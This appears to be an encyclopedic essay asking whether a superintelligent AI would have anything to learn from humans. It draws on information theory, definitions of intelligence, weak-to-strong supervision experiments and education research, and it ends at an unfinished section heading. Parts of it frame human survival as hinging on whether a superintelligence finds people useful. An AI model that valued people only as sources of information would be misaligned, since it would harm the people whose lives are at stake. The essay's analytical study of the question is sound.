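# Would a superintelligent AI have anything to learn from humans?

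## What the question asks and where it came from

Philosophers of artificial intelligence and people who study AI risk disagree about whether a superintelligent AI would have anything to learn from humans. Some people hold that greater intelligence makes a mind better at learning from any source, so a superintelligence would keep learning from humans and might learn more from them than they learn from one another. Others expect it to get everything it needs from its own reasoning, experiments and exchanges with copies of itself. The answer could matter for human survival, because some people argue that an AI with something to learn from humans would have a reason to keep them alive.

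The usual definition of superintelligence goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) described an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Those fields include social skills and wisdom as well as creative work in science. He left open what the mind runs on (a computer, a network of computers, cultured brain tissue) and whether it has conscious experience. He excluded companies and the scientific community because, he wrote, they are not intellects and they do many things worse than a single brain does. His example was that nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

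Bostrom's definition ranks minds by ability, not knowledge, and compares them with individual human brains. A mind could therefore outdo every living person in every subject and still not know many things that someone knows, such as how a particular patient felt this morning or why a certain foundry stopped using a certain alloy. No AI system today meets the definition. Even a chess program that beats every grandmaster doesn't, because it can do nothing else. What current systems gain from human input is therefore indirect evidence about superintelligence.

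"Learning from humans" can also mean several things. A person can teach the AI, choosing what to explain and in what order, or correct it when it makes a mistake. The AI can also study what people have written or recorded, or watch people, with or without their cooperation or knowledge. Teaching and correction require a living person who is willing to help, observation requires only a living person, and existing records require no one. People who find it obvious that a superintelligence would learn from us may be thinking of records, while people who find the idea absurd may be thinking of teaching, so the two groups may not actually disagree.

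### Three questions in one

The debate conflates three separate questions. The first is about capacity to learn, or how much the learner can extract from a given source. The second is about remaining information, or what the source could still add to everything the learner already knows. The third is about the value of information, or how much better the learner's decisions would be, on average, once it had the information, without counting the time and resources needed to get it.

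A learner's ability to learn, the amount a source could teach them, and the value of that information can vary independently. A retired judge with a great capacity to learn will find nothing new in the textbook she wrote herself. A six-year-old can understand almost none of a physics journal, though it contains plenty the child doesn't know. An adult who reads the telephone directory of a city he will never visit learns something new from every line, but none of it will change anything he does. A single word from a villager about which of two wells is poisoned may save a life, even though it contains very little information.

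Information theory makes the distinction precise. Let *T* be the truth about some matter, *S* what the source has to offer, and *K* what the learner already knows. The remaining information is the conditional mutual information *I*(*T*; *S* | *K*), the average amount by which *S* would reduce an ideal reasoner's uncertainty about *T* once that reasoner has *K*. This is the most a learner could gain on average, and its capacity to learn determines how close it gets. Decision theory defines the value of information as the expected payoff of the best choice made after hearing from the source, minus the expected payoff of the best choice made without it. For an ideal reasoner this value is never negative, and it is zero when nothing the source might say would change the choice. Even when the value is positive, the learner may not need the source, because a substitute (a record, an instrument,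 a simulation, another AI) may supply the same information using fewer resources.

These quantities also work against each other over time. A learner with a large capacity will usually have exhausted the sources it has already met, so the ability that makes it good at learning from people also tends to leave it less to learn from them. Much of the disagreement between the two camps is about which effect is larger.

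### A worked example

Suppose an AI answers yes/no questions correctly 90% of the time, and a person answers the same questions correctly 70% of the time. Yes and no are equally likely to be correct, and the errors are independent, so the person is just as likely to be wrong on questions the AI gets wrong as on questions it gets right.

Suppose an AI and a person answer the same thousand questions. The AI gets 900 right, and the person agrees with it on 630 of those and disagrees on 270. The AI gets 100 wrong, and the person makes the same mistake on 30 of those and answers the other 70 correctly. So they agree on 660 questions, and the AI is right on 630 of them, or about 95%. They disagree on 340, and the AI is right on 270 of them, or about 79%. The AI should therefore be 90% confident in its answer before it hears the person's, about 95% confident if they agree, and about 79% confident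 if they disagree.

The person has therefore told the AI something. One bit is the information needed to settle an evenly balanced yes/no question. At 90% confidence, the AI is about 0.47 bits short of certainty. After it hears the person, the average shortfall is about 0.43 bits, so the person has supplied about 0.04 bits. The same person would have supplied about 0.12 bits to a listener with no idea of the answer. Nearly two thirds of the person's information therefore overlaps with what the AI can already work out.

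But the AI's best answer never changes. Even when the person disagrees, the AI is still 79% likely to be right, so it should keep its answer. If its only job is to pick an answer, it will be right 90% of the time whether or not it consults the person, so the value of the information is zero.

Suppose the AI now has a different job, in which it acts on its answer only when its confidence is above 85%. This rule makes sense if, for instance, a correct action gains 3 units, a mistaken one loses 17, and holding back gains nothing, because at 85% confidence the expected gains and losses cancel. Working alone, the AI acts every time and averages 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 17 = 1 unit per question. If it consults the person and holds back whenever the person disagrees, it averages 0.63 × 3 − 0.03 × 17 = 1.38 units. The person's answer is now worth 0.38 units per question, and the AI should ask as long as asking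 loses less than that. The answer's value changed because the decision did, while the person and the AI's ability to learn stayed the same.

How much the AI can learn from a person depends heavily on whether their errors are independent. If the person has merely read the same report as the AI and repeats its conclusion, the AI learns nothing. The person may still be right 70% of the time, but neither their agreement nor their dissent should change the AI's confidence. When errors are independent, consulting more people helps. Three such people will all dissent from the AI on about 59 questions in a thousand, and on those questions its confidence should drop to about 41%, so it ought to switch to their answer. Its overall accuracy then rises from 90% to 91%. That gain is modest for three consultations, and it shrinks towards zero if the three people got their opinions from the same newspaper.

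So far the AI has treated the person as equally reliable on everything. Suppose instead that she is right 95% of the time on the half of the questions that concern her own trade, and 45% of the time on the rest, which still averages 70%. An AI that can tell the two halves apart should defer to her when she disagrees with it about her trade, where she will then be right about 68% of the time, and almost ignore her on the rest. Its accuracy rises to 92.5%, and it gets about 0.15 bits of information per question from the same answers that gave the less discerning AI 0.04. To this extent, it is true that a more intelligent mind learns more from people. But if the AI's own accuracy were 99%, it should remain about 84% confident even when she contradicted it about her trade, so it would keep its answer. An AI learns more from her when it can better judge when she is reliable, and less when it knows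 more on its own. The mathematics doesn't determine which effect will be larger for a superintelligence.

### What the word "intelligence" already assumes

Part of the dispute is about the meaning of words. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gathers some seventy definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers, and many of them mention learning. Among the earlier psychologists, W. F. Dearborn defined intelligence as "the capacity to learn or to profit by experience", and H. Woodrow defined it as "the capacity to acquire capacity". S. S. Colvin considered people intelligent insofar as they have learned, or can learn, to adjust to their environment.

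If intelligence is the capacity to learn, as Dearborn and Woodrow defined it, then a superintelligence has an enormous capacity to learn by definition, and no fact about minds could show otherwise. This is a acceptable choice of words, but the conclusion isn't a discovery about what future machines will do. It also leaves open whether people would have anything left to teach a superintelligence and whether the lesson would be worth the trouble. V. A. C. Henmon's 1921 definition, "the capacity for knowledge, and knowledge possessed", is even more awkward. On that definition, a superintelligence excels at learning but also already knows a great deal, so it has fewer opportunities to learn.

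Legg and Hutter's own definition emphasizes success. Intelligence, they write, "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They regard learning as implicit in this, since an agent must adapt to situations it could not have foreseen. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the longer paper in which they develop the definition, they test it against the old question of whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult, given that the child adapts fast but the adult makes fewer mistakes. They think the disagreement is about time scale. Solving a hard problem immediately depends mostly on experience, while solving it eventually may only require trying a vast number of possibilities, so they locate intelligence in between, in adapting as quickly as the problem allows.

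On this account, learning matters because it helps an agent reach its goals, and its source makes no difference. An agent that learned from instruments and its own trials would score as well as one that learned from people, provided that it did equally well in the end. The definition therefore leaves open whether a superintelligence would learn from humans. A superintelligence in Legg and Hutter's sense would learn from people wherever that helped it, so the answer depends again on the questions about remaining information and value.

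The AI researcher François Chollet puts more weight on learning. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) he defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, taking into account what it started with, how much practice it had and how far it had to generalise. He calls skill itself "merely the output of the process of intelligence". If two systems have similar built-in knowledge and get a similar amount of practice on tasks that nobody had prepared them for, Chollet considers the one that ends up more skilled to be more intelligent.

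His formal version splits this into a training phase and an evaluation phase. During training, the system meets a series of situations, responds to them, receives feedback and keeps rewriting what Chollet calls a skill program, a frozen version of its competence at that one task. Only the last skill program is evaluated, and its average score on new situations is the system's skill. Chollet calls the sequence of situations, responses and feedback in training the curriculum, and notes that it can represent teaching or a learner's own active exploration. The two camps could use these terms to state their disagreement, which is over whether humans can supply curricula that a superintelligence could not devise for itself.

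Chollet's definition includes a narrower version of Dearborn's claim that greater intelligence means more learning. It compares learners with equal knowledge and experience. A superintelligence would presumably have vastly more of both than any human pupil, so the comparison would not apply to it directly. An efficient learner also needs fewer lessons, since a mind that can learn in ten minutes what takes an apprentice ten years gets more from each minute with the master and finishes sooner.

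Not everyone accepts Chollet's account as a definition of intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary, grants that efficient skill acquisition is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that it covers the whole of such a broad concept. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of definitions, warns that the puzzles Chollet uses to put his definition into practice may end up measuring only aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle. It also warns that definitions based on performance risk being so loose that existing systems meet them trivially. It seems unwise to rely heavily on any single definition here. The meaning of Bostrom's phrase "much smarter" will depend on which one the reader has in mind.

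### From Butler to LessWrong

The idea that machines might surpass people and still need them is older than the computer. The English novelist Samuel Butler described it in June 1863 in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, which he signed "Cellarius". He predicted that people would become to machines what horses and dogs are to people, and that machines would treat people kindly because they depended on them. Butler's machines need human labour rather than human knowledge. People feed them, repair them, turn dead machines into new ones and, above all, build the next generation. Butler also saw that this dependence might end, since machines might one day reproduce by themselves, and he closed by urging his readers to declare war on them at once.

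Alan Turing brought learning into the question in a talk for BBC radio, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951), which proposed building a fairly simple machine and educating it. A "highly competent schoolmaster", kept ignorant of the machine's inner workings, would teach it, using one key to signal pleasure and another to signal pain. Turing thought this education would in practice be essential to producing a reasonably intelligent machine in a reasonably short time. Once the method had started, he expected the machines to outstrip our "feeble powers" before long, since they would not die and could "converse with each other to sharpen their wits". People would still have plenty to do in trying to keep their own intelligence up to the standard set by the machines. Turing gives an argument for why the machines need a schoolmaster early on. His only support for the idea that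 they could later do without one is his picture of immortal machines talking to each other, but such machines could also talk to people now and then.

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Irving John Good, who had worked under Turing as a wartime codebreaker, imagined a machine that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design better machines than people can, and these could design better ones again. The first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. Good's conclusion is about what people would still have to do, and it does not strictly follow that the machine would have nothing to learn from them. An architect who needs no help with the drawings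 can still learn from the people who will live in the house. Good also thought that humans had an advantage in imagination over the computers of his day. Even so, his argument became a premise for those who think that a superintelligence would be self-sufficient.

Sustained arguments on the other side were hard to find. In the early 2010s the researcher Kaj Sotala was surveying proposed responses to the dangers of advanced AI. He asked readers of LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, to help him fill a section headed "They Will Need Us". He wanted arguments that AIs would lose something essentially irreplaceable if they destroyed humanity, and he set aside the economic argument that trading with people might pay better than killing them. He was certain he had heard the claim more often than his sources suggested, but the section had only Butler and the philosopher J. R. Lucas, who had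 argued from Gödel's incompleteness theorem that minds are not machines. One reader objected that citing Butler made the position look like a straw man. Another pointed out that even if Lucas were right, an AI would hardly regret killing everyone just because no one was left to check its Gödel sentences.

Most of the other suggestions were not about learning. One reader had interviewed the novelist Vernor Vinge, who thought humans would be worth keeping as a kind of backup, since they would build machines again if all the machines failed. This is similar to Butler's idea that machines reproduce through people. Others brought up respect for one's creators, or the idea that machines can't be truly creative, though the reader who mentioned creativity noted that people usually use it to argue that such an AI is impossible.

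One reply did rest on learning. Its author expected many superintelligences to study their own origins intensely, because they might one day meet aliens, and human history would be a deep clue to what aliens could be like. He thought they would need something like billions of years to exhaust that history. The objectors granted, at least for the sake of argument, that an AI would have something to learn from humans. One wrote that studying even an inexhaustible source would have to be a better use of resources than anything else the AI could think of, and that other AIs might be a better guide to aliens because they would be more diverse than humans. Another objection was that the AI might study simulated people and so have no need for living ones.

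Sceptics have since stated their view more flatly. *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, asserts that once a superintelligence was working on a problem, including humans would almost never help.

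## The view that greater intelligence learns more from every source

The argument that a superintelligence would keep learning from humans starts with the observation that one listener can learn much more than another from the same speaker. Suppose a woman complains to a friend that a shop sold her boots that are too tight. The friend learns something about the shop. A doctor who hears the same complaint asks whether her old shoes pinch too, looks at her swollen ankles and suspects that her heart is failing. The doctor learned about her heart from her complaint, even though she was wrong about the boots and had no idea that anything was wrong with her heart.

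The doctor noticed more than the friend did in the same few words, and she allowed for the speaker's mistake. She also learned something the speaker didn't know, and most of the argument depends on this. A source doesn't have to know more than the learner, or even understand itself. Biologists, for example, learn from organisms that understand nothing at all. People would know less than a superintelligence, which is the obvious reason to doubt that it could learn from them, but that alone doesn't rule it out.

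### What biologists learned from bacteria

In 1987 Yoshizumi Ishino and colleagues in Osaka were reading the DNA around a gene in the gut bacterium *E. coli* when they found a stretch of 29 DNA letters repeated five times, with 32 letters of other DNA between copies. They reported that they didn't know what it was for. The Spanish microbiologist Francisco Mojica later found similar repeats, now called CRISPR, in very different microbes. In 2003 he began comparing the DNA between the repeats with public databases. Some of it matched viruses that attack bacteria, and some microbes carrying a piece of a virus were known to resist that virus. Mojica concluded that the microbes keep pieces of past attackers and use them to recognise the same attackers again, and he published the idea in 2005.

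Two years later, researchers at the food company Danisco tested it on a bacterium used to make yogurt. They exposed the bacteria to viruses and found that the survivors had added pieces matching the viruses' DNA to their own. Inserting such pieces made the bacteria resistant, and removing them took the resistance away. In 2012 Emmanuelle Charpentier, Jennifer Doudna and colleagues showed that Cas9, a protein from this defence system, could cut DNA wherever the experimenter chose. Within a year, other laboratories had used it to edit human cells.

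Biologists got one of the most useful tools in their field from bacteria, even though no bacterium could have explained it. The gap in understanding between a bacterium and a biologist is about as wide as such gaps get, so a large gap in intelligence doesn't by itself stop the more intelligent side from learning.

The repeats were in print for eighteen years before anyone explained them, and what changed in that time was mostly what readers knew. Mojica needed databases of viral DNA, which barely existed in 1987. As readers learned more, the information they could still get from the repeats increased. In the notation of information theory, *I*(*T*; *S* | *K*) can increase when *K* grows. For example, a six-digit number on a slip of paper becomes useful once you know which safe it opens. For the same reason, a superintelligence that knew far more than we do about cells, brains or economies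 might find things in human behaviour that no human can find there.

Biologists have catalogued an enormous number of oddities in bacteria, and very few turned into tools, so one success shouldn't be given too much weight. The biologists also learned by taking apart a mechanism that evolution had built by trial and error, not by being taught. People contain such mechanisms too, in their immune systems for instance, but a superintelligence that learned from people in this way would be treating them as specimens.

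### Why free evidence never hurts an ideal reasoner

Noticing more helps a learner only if looking at the evidence leaves it better off. The best-known argument that it always does is a 1967 proof by Irving John Good, who also wrote the 1965 paper on ultraintelligent machines. He showed that a rational agent never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before it decides. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the idea back to a 1931 paper by Hosiasson and an unpublished note by the philosopher Frank Ramsey.

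The proof is short. Suppose an agent has to choose one of several acts, *A*₁ to *A*ₙ, and can first learn the answer to some question, whose possible answers are *E*₁, *E*₂ and so on. If it chooses now, it takes the act with the highest expected utility. Call that act *A*. If it looks first, it can take whichever act is best given the answer. *A* is still available after every answer, so the act it takes then is at least as good as *A*, judged by what it knows at that point. The agent now averages over the answers, weighting each by how likely it currently thinks that answer is:

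Σₖ *P*(*E*ₖ) · maxⱼ *EU*(*A*ⱼ | *E*ₖ) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ *P*(*E*ₖ) · *EU*(*A*ⱼ | *E*ₖ) = maxⱼ *EU*(*A*ⱼ)

The left side is the expected utility of looking first, and the right side is the expected utility of choosing now. The difference between them is the value of the information.

The proof doesn't require the source to be reliable. A person who is wrong about yes/no questions 80% of the time is exactly as informative as one who is right 80% of the time, if the listener knows this and reverses the answers. If the listener can't tell whether someone is lying, it can give little weight to what that person says. An ideal reasoner therefore has no reason to ignore what people say, however confused they are.

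This result depends on several assumptions, though. The agent must maximise expected utility and revise its beliefs by conditionalisation, which means that its new degree of belief in anything is its old degree of belief given what it has just learned. Good also assumed that the agent learns the answer for certain, but Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended the result to uncertain evidence, such as a glimpse of a cloth by candlelight. Gathering the evidence must also not change the facts that determine how the agent's options turn out. For example, a general who hears a foreign power asking whether he plans to attack may attack because of the question. The blog post *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls the conclusion, as usually stated, "clearly false" because the proof relies on presuppositions that the statement leaves out.

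A superintelligence might meet the conditions on reasoning better than any person does. The condition that evidence be free is harder to meet, because listening takes time and computing power that even a mind with a lot of both could use for other things. Good's result also concerns what the agent expects, so an agent can follow it and still be misled by bad luck. The result applies to a thermometer as much as to a person. It gives a superintelligence a reason not to ignore people when listening is free, but it doesn't show whether a more intelligent agent gains more from them than a less intelligent one.

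### Learners with limits

Ordinary information theory ignores limits on a learner's computing power, so it can't be used to compare a strong learner with a weak one. By its measure, an encrypted letter contains as much information as the same letter in plain text, because a reader with unlimited computing power could break the code. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) proposed a measure that depends on what the reader can compute.

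They describe a learner by the set of prediction rules it is able to use, which they call *V*. Each rule takes in what the source provides, *X*, and gives a probability to every possible value of *Y*, the thing the learner wants to predict. The learner's uncertainty is the average surprise it suffers when it uses the best rule in its set. The usable information is the amount by which the source reduces that uncertainty:

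*I*ᵥ(*X* → *Y*) = *H*ᵥ(*Y*) − *H*ᵥ(*Y* | *X*)

Here *H*ᵥ(*Y*) is the learner's uncertainty without the source, and *H*ᵥ(*Y* | *X*) is the learner's uncertainty with it. The measure equals ordinary mutual information if the set contains every possible rule. If no rule in the set can break the code, the encrypted letter gives the learner almost no usable information, and deciphering the letter creates some.

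Xu and colleagues prove that if one learner can use every rule another can, and more, the stronger learner's uncertainty is never higher than the weaker one's, with or without the source. They also prove that the usable information is never negative. But it need not grow with the learner's ability, because it is the difference between the learner's uncertainty without the source and with it, and both can fall as the learner improves.

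Weather forecasting is a simple case that fits their definitions. In a valley where nine days in ten are dry, a shepherd correctly predicts every evening whether it will rain the next day. One learner can only think "certainly dry", "certainly wet" or "fifty-fifty". Without the shepherd it has to settle for fifty-fifty, since a single mistaken certainty would be infinitely surprising, and this leaves it one bit short of knowing the next day's weather. A stronger learner can keep track of frequencies, so it knows that rain has a 10% chance and is only about 0.47 bits short. The shepherd's forecast removes both shortfalls, so the weaker learner gains more than twice as much from it. If the shepherd spoke in a code that only the stronger learner could break, the order would reverse, because the weaker learner would gain nothing.

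A more intelligent mind does not always gain more information from every source. Xu and colleagues' result supports only the claim that a more capable learner ends up at least as well informed as a less capable one. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) makes the similar claim that a more capable learner can encode more information about its environment, but this covers everything the learner takes in, not what it gets from one informant.

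The theorem assumes that the learner picks the best rule it has, but a learner with a very large set of rules and only a few examples may pick one that fits chance patterns in the data. The gain is also an average, and *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) points out that it can be negative in a single case, meaning the learner would have predicted better if it had ignored what it was told.

A more recent theory suggests that greater ability can sometimes leave a learner with less to learn from the same data. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) measures how much structure, as opposed to random detail, a learner with limited computing power can extract from data. One example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few fixed rules. Recognisable objects form on the grid, such as "gliders", which move across it. A learner with limited computing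 power benefits from learning what kinds of objects there are and how they behave. A learner with unlimited power doesn't need to learn this, because it can calculate every future state from the rules.

Some human knowledge may resemble the gliders. A sailor's rules about clouds are a great help to someone who can't simulate the atmosphere. But any physical superintelligence would have limits too, and weather quickly becomes impossible to calculate exactly, so the argument reduces the number of useful human rules of thumb, but not to zero.

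### Pupils that surpass their teachers

Experiments with AI systems offer evidence on whether a capable learner can get good results from a poor teacher. In the best-known one, reported in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI studied whether people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. They had no such systems to test, so they used a weak AI model in place of the human supervisor.

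The researchers first trained a small language model, the teacher, on correct answers to a task. They then trained a much larger model, the student, only on the teacher's answers to new questions, including the wrong ones. They also trained the same large model on correct answers to set a ceiling. They mainly measured how much of the gap between the teacher's score and the ceiling the student closed. If the teacher scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the student reaches 75%, the student has closed half the gap. A student that only copied the teacher would score 60% and close none of it.

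The student models almost always outperformed their teachers. On 22 language tasks, including questions about ethics and common sense, a GPT-4 model with a teacher at the level of GPT-2, a far weaker model from 2019, typically recovered about half the performance gap. In the pairing with the largest difference between teacher and student, the student recovered about 25% of the gap, and nearly 80% when training also rewarded it for keeping its own confident answers. Larger students were also less likely to repeat the teacher's mistakes.

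On chess puzzles, by contrast, students with the smallest teachers recovered almost none of the gap, and for any given teacher, larger students recovered a smaller share of it than smaller students did. On a third task, predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap. When the gap between teacher and student was large, students on this task often improved early in training and then got worse, because they had begun to learn the teacher's errors.

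By Burns and colleagues' own account, the students learned very little about the subject from their teachers. The large model already had most of the relevant knowledge from its earlier training, and the weak labels mainly served to bring it out. The labels supplied little information, though it was valuable in this experiment. The knowledge they brought out also came largely from people, since the models had read a vast amount of human writing, which probably included questions like those in the tests. A side experiment makes this worry less serious, because an image model that had learned from unlabelled pictures surpassed AlexNet, an early image classifier, after training on AlexNet's labels.

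Researchers have since worked on why students surpass their teachers. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) gives a mathematical account that assumes the student, the stronger model, already has knowledge relevant to the task. In *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026), the student benefits from stopping training early because it learns the main pattern in the teacher's answers before it absorbs too many of the mistakes. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) observes that the usual explanations all give the student some structural advantage over the teacher, and asks whether a student with the same capacity and training rule could still do better. If so, a student could outperform its teacher without being more intelligent.

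The most useful numbers on this question come from *Trust Functions* (2026), which is about teaching a student model when to trust a weak teacher. It reports each student's accuracy on a test of reasoning about social situations, before and after plain training on the weak teacher's answers. These results show how much students of different sizes gained from the same teacher.

| Student (size in billions of parameters) | Teacher's accuracy | Student before | Student after | Gain in points |
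|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2, 1 | 38.5% | 38.5% | 46.5% | 8.0 |
| OLMo2, 7 | 38.5% | 51.7% | 61.2% | 9.5 |
| OLMo2, 13 | 38.5% | 62.2% | 67.0% | 4.8 |
| Qwen3, 0.6 | 43.6% | 43.6% | 52.6% | 9.0 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 | 43.6% | 53.1% | 62.4% | 9.3 |
| Qwen3, 4 | 43.6% | 52.5% | 61.6% | 9.1 |
| Qwen3, 8 | 43.6% | 54.2% | 67.1% | 12.9 |
| Qwen3, 14 | 43.6% | 55.8% | 72.2% | 16.4 |

In the Qwen family, the largest student gained nearly twice as much as the smallest. The largest OLMo student gained the least in its family, partly because it was already good at the test. Even correct answers would have raised its score by only 8.1 points. One test is limited evidence, but the pattern is consistent with the mathematics of usable information, which allows greater ability to raise the gain from a source and a better starting point to lower it.

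A second line of experiments replaces the single weak teacher with a crowd. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained small models to play chess by predicting the next move in human games from the website Lichess. The models saw no board and no rules, only the written moves and the results. One model learned only from players rated up to 1000 and another from players rated up to 1300, and both reached a rating of around 1500. (Ratings are a measure of strength, and 1000 is a weak club player at best.)

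They did this by a kind of majority vote. When many weak players face the same position, they tend to agree on good moves but make different blunders, so a model that always plays the move it considers most likely avoids most of the blunders. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model that instead imitates the whole mixture of players, blunders included, can never do better than the best of them. The improvement came mostly from a small number of positions in each game where a mistake would have been serious.

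A third model, which learned from players rated up to 1500, did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues think this is because its sources were less varied. They found that the variety of moves in common positions fell as the rating limit rose. A player rated 1000 may play roughly like a 1500 player who makes random slips, but random slips do not explain the difference between a 1500 player and a 2000 player. Zhang and colleagues also say that their result concerns the removal of errors and is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond human experts.

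In a broader follow-up, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), Abreu, Zhang and colleagues invented a world of fictional people and places and simulated experts who each knew part of it and were wrong about the rest. When each expert knew only 20% of the facts but they made different mistakes, a model that learned from 100 of them answered over 80% of questions correctly. When each expert knew as little as 1% but wrote mainly about that 1%, a model that learned from enough of them got nearly everything right.

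Combining knowledge from different experts was harder. Some questions required one fact from each of two experts, so no single expert could answer them. The model got 34% of these right, compared with 20% for simple guessing strategies. When it wrote out the intermediate step, it got over 60% right. In early trials, larger models did little better at this than smaller ones.

These experiments offer decent support for the claim that a capable learner can know more than any of the people it learned from. The extra knowledge was spread over many people whose errors and specialities differed, and the gain fades when the sources are all alike. None of the experiments shows a learner that already exceeds all of its sources in every subject still improving by consulting them, which is the situation a superintelligence would be in. Abreu and colleagues note that their scheme does not cover the discovery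 of skills that none of the experts had.

### Able students and expert students

*Aptitudes and Instructional Methods* (1977), by Lee Cronbach and Richard Snow, collected decades of research on whether able people learn more from the same teaching. The most persistent pattern was that able students pulled furthest ahead when the teaching was loosely structured and left them to organise the material themselves. Weaker students caught up somewhat when the teacher laid out every step. Even this pattern was unreliable, and many of the effects Cronbach and Snow looked for appeared in one study but not in the next.

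*An astonishing regularity in student learning rate* (Koedinger, Carvalho and colleagues, 2023), a much larger study, seems at first to contradict them. It analysed over a million steps of student work from 27 datasets gathered by educational software. After the usual lectures and readings, students began practising at about 65% accuracy on average. Their starting levels differed a good deal, but they improved by similar amounts with each further round of practice. Students "are starting in different places and ending in different places", Koedinger told The Hechinger Report in *The myth of the quick learner*. *Replicating an "Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate"*, by Simpson, Norberg and Fancsali, found strong support for the result in another large and varied sample.

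Skycak, in *Critique of Paper*, objects that the learning rates differ more than the wording suggests, and that the method in effect assumes students learned nothing from the lectures and readings. A student who learned most of the material from the lecture could then get the same learning rate as one who learned almost none of it, and the difference between them would count as a difference in starting point. That seems a serious objection if the question is who learns fastest overall.

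The two bodies of research are more compatible than they first appear. Educational software is among the most structured forms of teaching, with small steps and immediate feedback. Cronbach and Snow's pattern suggests that ability should matter least there, and more when nobody has arranged the material for the learner. A superintelligence that studied people would mostly be working with unarranged material, such as conversations, habits and half-finished arguments, so the pattern supports the view that it would learn much more from people than we do. This is an enormous extrapolation, however, because all these students were human, and the difference in ability between the strongest and the weakest may be tiny compared with the difference between any of them and a superintelligence.

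Teaching that helps novices can also hinder experts, which Slava Kalyuga, John Sweller and colleagues call the expertise reversal effect. In one of their studies, trainees new to electrical wiring learned more from a diagram with built-in explanations, but after further training they did better with the bare diagram. The usual explanation is that people can hold only a few things in mind at once, so an expert who has to read what she already knows wastes effort reconciling it with her own understanding.

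This doesn't contradict Good's theorem, which assumes that using information takes no resources, because the explanations took up attention. A superintelligence might have enough attention to process redundant explanations without harm, but it still wouldn't benefit from them.

### Deutsch's universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch defends a version of the view that doesn't depend on measurements of ability. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) he argues that people are "universal explainers", able in principle to understand anything that any mind can. He compares people to computers. Once a computer can run any program, it can compute anything that any other machine can, and better machines differ from it only in speed and memory. Deutsch thinks that human minds crossed a similar threshold for creating explanations. An AI that could create explanations would have crossed it too.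 It would be a person in the sense that matters, and it couldn't have ideas that people could never grasp.

He combines this with the philosopher Karl Popper's view that we can't safely derive theories from evidence. We guess and then look for mistakes, and no method guarantees that any mind will find them all. A superintelligence would therefore always be wrong about something, and a critic wouldn't have to be more intelligent to spot the error, just as a junior clerk can find a misplaced decimal in an engineer's calculation.

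If Deutsch is right, a superintelligence could discuss its ideas with us, contrary to the common view that it would stand to us as we stand to ants. This part of his argument has some force even for readers who doubt the analogy with computers. Whether the threshold he describes exists is a hard question, and nobody has given a proof for minds comparable to Turing's for machines.

But universal learners can still differ greatly in speed. A Foresight Institute post on universal learning machines, which could in theory learn anything that any other learning machine can, notes that the concept "completely ignores the factor of speed". A pocket calculator with unlimited memory and time could be programmed to do everything a supercomputer does, but it would be too slow to forecast the weather. A mind that thought a million times faster than a person would get through a thousand years of thought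 in about nine hours, and it might find a mistake in its own argument before a human critic had finished reading it.

Critics also differ in how many mistakes they catch. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 mistakes in a huge piece of work and finds 990 of them. A human reviewer who catches 5% of any set of mistakes will, on average, find half a mistake among the remaining ten. Another AI that catches 99% will find nearly all ten, as long as it was built differently enough not to share the first one's blind spots. Copies of the first AI may find none. Deutsch gives a good reason to think that human criticism would never be worthless in principle. Whether it would be worth waiting for depends on how often people catch mistakes that the AI and its other critics miss, which can't be inferred from universality.

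The same post contains a better argument for outside critics, though it serves another purpose there. A learner that is fast at some kinds of problem tends to be slow at others, because its speed comes from built-in assumptions that don't suit every problem. The scientific community gets around this because it includes many people with different assumptions. A single superintelligence, however fast, might have one set of assumptions and keep missing the same things, which would give it a reason to want critics unlike itself, whether people or AIs with a different design.

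### The same advantage with every other source

The main objection is that the abilities that would help a superintelligence learn from humans would also make it better at learning from everything else. This applies even if it would notice more in what people say and do, correct for our mistakes, learn things about us that we don't know and perhaps benefit from our criticism. If it could detect heart failure from a complaint about boots, it could also learn more from a blood sample, a telescope image or a drop of pond water.

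Suppose a mind learns 2 units of information from an hour studying people and 3 from an hour with laboratory instruments. A mind ten times better at both would learn 20 and 30. It would learn ten times as much from people, but if it had to choose between the two, choosing people would mean learning 10 units less than it could have, compared with 1 unit less for the first mind.

The objection fails if greater intelligence improves learning from people more than learning from other sources. It might, because people design instruments and textbooks so that ordinary minds can get most of the content out of them, whereas nobody designed human behaviour to be easy to learn from, and ordinary minds presumably miss a lot of it. The research on able students and loosely structured teaching also supports this. But very little of the universe was designed to be easy to learn from. The repeats in bacterial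 DNA, for example, went unexplained for eighteen years. If a superintelligence has its greatest advantage with material like this, people would be one such source among a great many.

A superintelligence would also learn from its own calculations. Finzi and colleagues argue that a learner with limited computing power can gain new structure from computation alone, as a mathematician does by working out the consequences of a few axioms, so a better thinker also gets more out of thinking. A superintelligence could be extremely good at learning from people and still learn more, and sooner, from other sources.

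## The view that a superintelligence would need no human teachers

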